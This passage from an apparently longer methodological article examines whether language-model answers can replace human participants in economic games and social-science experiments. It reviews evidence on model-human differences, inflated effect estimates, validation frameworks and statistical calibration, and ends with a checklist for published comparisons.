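| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every reasoning model, from o3-mini down, contributed less than every non-reasoning model. o1-mini's explanations of its choices often included the argument that a player in the group without sanctions earns most by contributing nothing. This is correct for a player who cares only about their own tokens, as long as there is someone else in the group. The reasoning models' choices were closer to the self-interested benchmark, and further from people's choices, than those of the other models.

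Even the cooperative models cooperated differently from people. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone.

The comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the free-riding, because o1-mini and Llama differ in many other ways. o3-mini's contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although the 12.6 comes from a single run, and seven copies responding to each other in one game are closer to one observation than to seven. The researchers repeated the game for Llama and o1-mini with other settings and a different style of prompt, and the contrast between the two models remained.

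Bin Tareaf's experiment with Qwen3-8B is a cleaner test of reasoning itself, since only the prompt changed. When the model reasoned before choosing, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from far above the human range to below it. Bin Tareaf concludes that reasoning training made R1-Distill more responsive to the situation but no more like people. That conclusion is about one small model, but Binz and colleagues, who compared each reasoning model with its own base model, also found that reasoning training made predictions of human choices worse.

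## Using model answers in place of human data

A model whose choices differ from people's can still be useful, depending on what a researcher uses it for. For example, an economist might want to test whether dictators in a dictator game give more when they know the recipient's first name. She could use a model to pilot the study and find unclear instructions, to predict whether knowing the name will raise or lower gifts, or to replace human participants altogether and estimate the share people give.

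Mistakes cost more in some of these uses than in others, so the uses need different evidence.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting a study | Small, because a human study follows | The model finds problems that human pilots also find |
| Predicting an effect's direction | The researcher tests a useless idea or drops a good one | Correct predictions for new experiments, including those where nothing happened |
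| Estimating a human quantity | The published figure is wrong | Human answers to the same question from the same population |

### Pilots and exploratory studies

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can already use models, cautiously, for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. They consider four other uses more ambitious: repeating a published study exactly, checking how much a result depends on the methods chosen, running a complete study without people when people could have taken part, and running one when they couldn't, as in a test of a large-scale policy.

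They name five obstacles, all of which they think researchers can overcome. Models' answers vary too little and misrepresent some social groups. Models also tend to give answers that please the user, may reach human-like answers differently from how people do, and may fail in unfamiliar settings. Their suggestions include asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing a person. They also suggest publicly registering the model's predictions before collecting human data, which they had not yet seen anyone do.

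Some pilot work hardly depends on whether the model resembles people. Researchers can use a model to check whether a payoff table contradicts the instructions, or to invent data for testing their analysis. The invented data only have to be possible, and Hullman and colleagues suggest asking for some that contradict the researcher's expectations as well as some that fit them. Using a model to test whether a phrase will sway people is riskier, because models often respond to changes of wording that people ignore.

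### Predicting which way an effect goes

The strongest evidence for using model answers in place of human data comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples, with 105,165 participants. These experiments measured 476 treatment effects, the changes that a message or other intervention caused in people's average answers. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the effects in its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

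Anthis and colleagues report that, after adjustment for measurement error, the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.84 for laypeople's forecasts and 0.82 for GPT-3.5. They add that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well the model did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a good forecast would be most valuable. Recall is unlikely to fully explain the correlations, because models' predictions have also correlated highly with the results of studies that could not have been in their training data, as Jessica Hullman noted in a 2025 blog post.

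A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the results. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, reports that in the version of the study published in *Nature*, GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size. Its predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

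Inflated effects are a problem even in a pilot, because researchers use the expected effect to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An economist who relied on a prediction twice the true size would recruit a quarter of the people she needs, and if she had planned for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, her real chance would be about 29%. If she also relied on the narrow spread of model answers, she would recruit even fewer people.

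Cui and colleagues tested models on 156 experiments from psychology and management in which people respond to written scenarios. According to the summary by Hoq and Weninger (2026) in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Whether a first name matters more to older dictators than to younger ones is a question about an interaction. Hullman and colleagues add that simulated and human effect sizes correlated at only about 0.5, and that replication fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

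Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulated data. Suppose researchers use a model to screen 100 possible interventions, 20 of which work. At the highest rates Cui and colleagues report, the model would give significant results for 16 of the 20 that work and 66 of the 80 that don't. About 20% of its positive results would be correct, no better than choosing at random. Human experiments with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% false-positive rate would also pick out 16 that work, but only 4 that don't.

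That rate is close to a worst case, since other models had lower rates and some of the original studies may have missed real effects. But it shows why counting successful replications is not enough. A researcher who uses a model to choose between interventions should rank them by predicted effect size and ignore statistical significance, because almost any difference will be significant with thousands of model answers.

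Even the direction of a model's estimated effect is less certain when the true effect is small, as many effects in social science are. Across four example experiments by Manning and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's estimates had the right sign for 10 of 12 causal relationships, and the two failures were among the smaller effects.

### One experiment, three models

Hoq and Weninger's own experiment, from April 2026, shows how much the choice of model matters. They used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half had also seen a label with an AI system's verdict on the headline, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For every human rating, the researchers gave each of three models a short description of the person, the same headline and any label. They then ran the same statistical tests on the human and simulated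 ratings.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by seeing labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Extra points for headlines from one's own political side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Correlation with people's rating changes | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The last row compares how much the labels changed ratings of particular headlines within each political group. All three models followed the human pattern fairly well and showed a significant effect of seeing labels. A study that checked only for significance would have accepted Llama as a substitute for people, even though the labels explained more than 50 times as much variation in its ratings as in people's.

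Part of that gap may come from how the effect is measured. The share of variation that a label explains depends on how much ratings vary for other reasons, and Hoq and Weninger ran the models at a temperature of zero, which reduces random variation. If a label raises the average rating by half a point, it explains about 1% of the variation when ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but 20% when the standard deviation is 0.5. Comparisons should therefore also report effects in the original units.

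GPT-5.2 came close to people on all three measures, but nobody could have known that without the human ratings. Llama and Gemma are much smaller, so the experiment can't show whether other large models would come as close.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether researchers can pick the right model for a new experiment by choosing the one whose answers look most human. They found only a weak correlation between the realism of a model's answers and the accuracy of its estimated treatment effects. Choosing models, prompts or target populations for their realism could even make the estimates worse. The pattern held in two further experiments covering 12 and 27 countries, with 20,785 participants.

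An invented version of the first-name experiment shows how this can happen.

| | Gift without name | Gift with name | Effect of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 32% | +4 points |
| Model A | 29% | 31% | +2 points |
| Model B | 48% | 52% | +4 points |

Model A's averages are within a point of people's, but it shows only half the effect of the name. Model B's averages are off by 20 points in both conditions, so the error cancels out when the economist subtracts one condition from the other. She would prefer Model A for estimating how much people give and Model B for estimating the name's effect.

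A level shift cancels only if it is the same in both conditions, and with models it often isn't. In the disaster game described earlier, most models paid about the same whether the risk was 10% or 90%, so the effect of risk estimated from their answers would be close to zero. Li and Ji found that realism and accuracy diverged more for behaviour than for attitudes. The models seemed to infer an intervention's effect on behaviour from its effect on attitudes. This is a problem for economic games, which measure behaviour.

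### Why a good record does not carry over

Many researchers show that a model resembles people in some studies and then treat its answers as interchangeable with human ones in related studies. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They accept it for much exploratory work but argue that it can't support a confirmatory study, in which a researcher tests a hypothesis and reports an estimate with a stated margin of error.

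Their argument draws on work by Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which a researcher could simply replace human answers with model answers. The model must not have trained on the kind of scenario being studied, because its accuracy on familiar studies would otherwise overstate its accuracy on new ones. Its errors also must not change the averages and relationships that the analysis depends on.

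The condition on errors is harder to meet, because even small errors can greatly distort results if they differ between groups. Suppose younger people give 26% and older people give 30%, and the two groups are the same size. A model gives 23% for younger people and 33% for older people. Its overall average of 28% is correct and its estimate for each group is off by only 3 points, but it makes the age difference 10 points instead of 4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis using those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

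To show that a model's errors are harmless in a new study, a researcher would need human answers from that study, and once she had them she would no longer need the model as a substitute. Evidence from another topic can't replace those answers, particularly if models have machine bias, whose direction changes from one topic to the next.

All experimental science extrapolates. Economists apply results from students to other adults, though they can't prove that the two groups behave alike. But researchers have much more experience with how people differ from one another than with how models' errors change between tasks. Hullman and colleagues don't rule out all generalization, since researchers can use a random sample of games, like Manning and Horton's, to measure how accurate a model is across the set the games were drawn from.

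### Correcting model answers with human ones

For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues instead recommend statistical calibration. The researcher collects human answers for some of the profiles, measures how the model's answers differ from them, and uses that difference to correct the estimate. The model can be badly biased without biasing the result, though the method needs enough human data to work reliably.

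Take a dictator game in which a model answers for 5,000 profiles and gives 0.45 of the money on average. For another 200 profiles, drawn from the same population, the researcher has both human and model answers. Those people give 0.28 on average, and the model gives 0.46 for the same profiles. One method, *prediction-powered inference*, estimates the human average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

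Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average human answer for the $n$ = 200 profiles, $\bar{f}_n$ is the model's average for the same profiles, and $\bar{f}_N$ is its average for the other $N$ = 5,000. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the model's answers count. With $\lambda$ = 1,

$$\hat{\theta} = 0.28 - (0.46 - 0.45) = 0.27$$

The model's large level shift cancels out because it affects both of the model's averages. The model gives slightly more for these 200 profiles than for the other 5,000, which suggests that the 200 people are slightly more generous than the population. The estimate therefore moves down by a point.

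Subtracting the model's error produces the same result. The model gives 0.18 too much for the 200 profiles, and 0.45 minus 0.18 is again 0.27. A more detailed version estimates this error separately for different kinds of profile, but it needs enough human answers for each kind.

### How many people the model answers are worth

The correction removes the bias, but the model answers are useful only if they also make the estimate more precise. The variance of the corrected average is

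$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right) - \frac{2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human and model answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and the model's answer for that person's profile. Suppose these are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25. With $\lambda$ = 1, the variance falls from 0.0003125 for the 200 people alone to 0.000302. About 207 people would give the same precision, so the 5,000 model answers are worth about seven extra people.

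Choosing the best weight, here about 0.6, raises the gain to about 13 people.

| Data | Estimated gift | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 model answers, uncorrected | 45% | 0.14 points | – |
| 200 people | 28% | 1.77 points | 200 |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 1 | 27% | 1.74 points | 207 |
| Both, $\lambda$ = 0.6 | 27.4% | 1.71 points | 213 |

The uncorrected model average has by far the smallest standard error and is the only estimate that is badly wrong.

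With the best weight, the equivalent number of people is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

A weak correlation between the model's answers and people's answers helps little because the benefit depends on the square of the correlation. At 0.25, the model's answers account for only about 6% of the variation between people. The remaining 94% is chance variation in who was sampled, which only more people can reduce. Increasing the 5,000 model answers to a million would add less information than adding one more person.

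| Correlation with individuals | Extra people gained per 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.40 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.70 | 178 |
| 0.90 | 704 |

The digital twins and personas described earlier reached correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28, and because of over-determination, richer personas don't necessarily raise them.

Making the model's answers more varied doesn't help either, unless the extra variation matches real differences between people. If the model's standard deviation rose from 0.10 to the human 0.25 while the correlation stayed at 0.25, a weight of $\lambda$ = 1 would give the study the precision of 130 people, fewer than it started with. The best weight would fall to about 0.24, and using it would restore the gain of 13 people. Researchers should therefore estimate the weight from the data instead of setting it to 1.

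Actual gains have been similar to those in the example. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and found gains of up to 14%.

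Whether that is worth the effort depends on the size of the study. If each participant costs €5, 13 extra people would cost €65, and the economist might prefer to recruit them. At the same price, the gain for Broska and colleagues' sample would be worth more than €6,000. Better models could increase these gains, but only up to a limit, because the same person often answers the same question differently on another day.

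Calibration also works for treatment effects. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, treat model predictions as extra measurements in a randomized experiment that still has human subjects. They work out when several kinds of correction improve precision, including one that tunes the weight on the predictions separately for each condition. Their software helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between human subjects and model predictions.

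### Matching the test to the use

Calibration shows how to use a model's answers once human data exist, but a researcher may first want to know what a synthetic sample gets right. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues propose a framework that starts from the intended use and distinguishes three kinds of validity:

| Validity | What must match | Use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Each respondent's answer | Filling in missing answers |
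| Distributional | The average, spread and shape of all answers | Describing how opinion varies |
| Substantive | Differences between groups and links between variables | Comparing countries or age groups |

They don't combine these into a single score because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Their European survey on artificial intelligence and work shows why. The next table covers general attitudes to the technology, measured on a scale from 1 to 4. For comparison, it includes a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on other respondents' real answers.

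| | Correlation with individuals | Spread (people = 1) | Correlation with country averages | Education differences (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | – | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 3.36 |

GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the spread of human answers but was the least accurate on differences between countries. Claude reproduced the size of education differences almost exactly, but its answers had only about half the human spread. Grok put the education groups in nearly the right order but made the differences between them more than three times too large. The random forest predicted individuals best and had an even narrower spread than Claude, so a narrow spread isn't unique to language models. Any method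 that predicts the typical answer for each profile will leave out much of the variation between people with that profile.

Results for one topic did not carry over even to another part of the same questionnaire. On specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff, all four models were too negative, and GPT-4.1 mini's correlation with the country averages fell to 0.19.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are more optimistic than Hullman and colleagues about synthetic samples, but the two positions are compatible. The framework tests a synthetic sample against human answers to the same questions, so it doesn't justify using the model on questions people haven't answered. It also doesn't test causal effects, so a researcher who wants to know what an intervention does needs experimental evidence and has to decide in advance how large an error she can accept.

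### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Did the people and the model have the same rules, instructions and stakes? If not, look for an estimate of how much the difference matters.
2. Did the researchers vary the wording, order and labels, and report the adjusted response?
3. Does the sample size count wordings or models, or only repeated answers from one model?
4. Does a claimed match rest on an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance, or only on a non-significant difference?
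5. Did the researchers compare the spread as well as the average, and did the model beat a simple benchmark such as random choice?
6. Could the model have known the published result, and did the researchers also test it on new or altered games?
7. If the model used personas, did the researchers check the size of group differences against human data, and individual answers if the conclusions depend on them?
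8. Does the evidence fit the use? Matching averages doesn't validate an effect, and a correctly predicted direction doesn't validate its size.
9. If model answers enter the final estimate, did the researchers correct them with human answers from the same study, and how many extra people were they worth?
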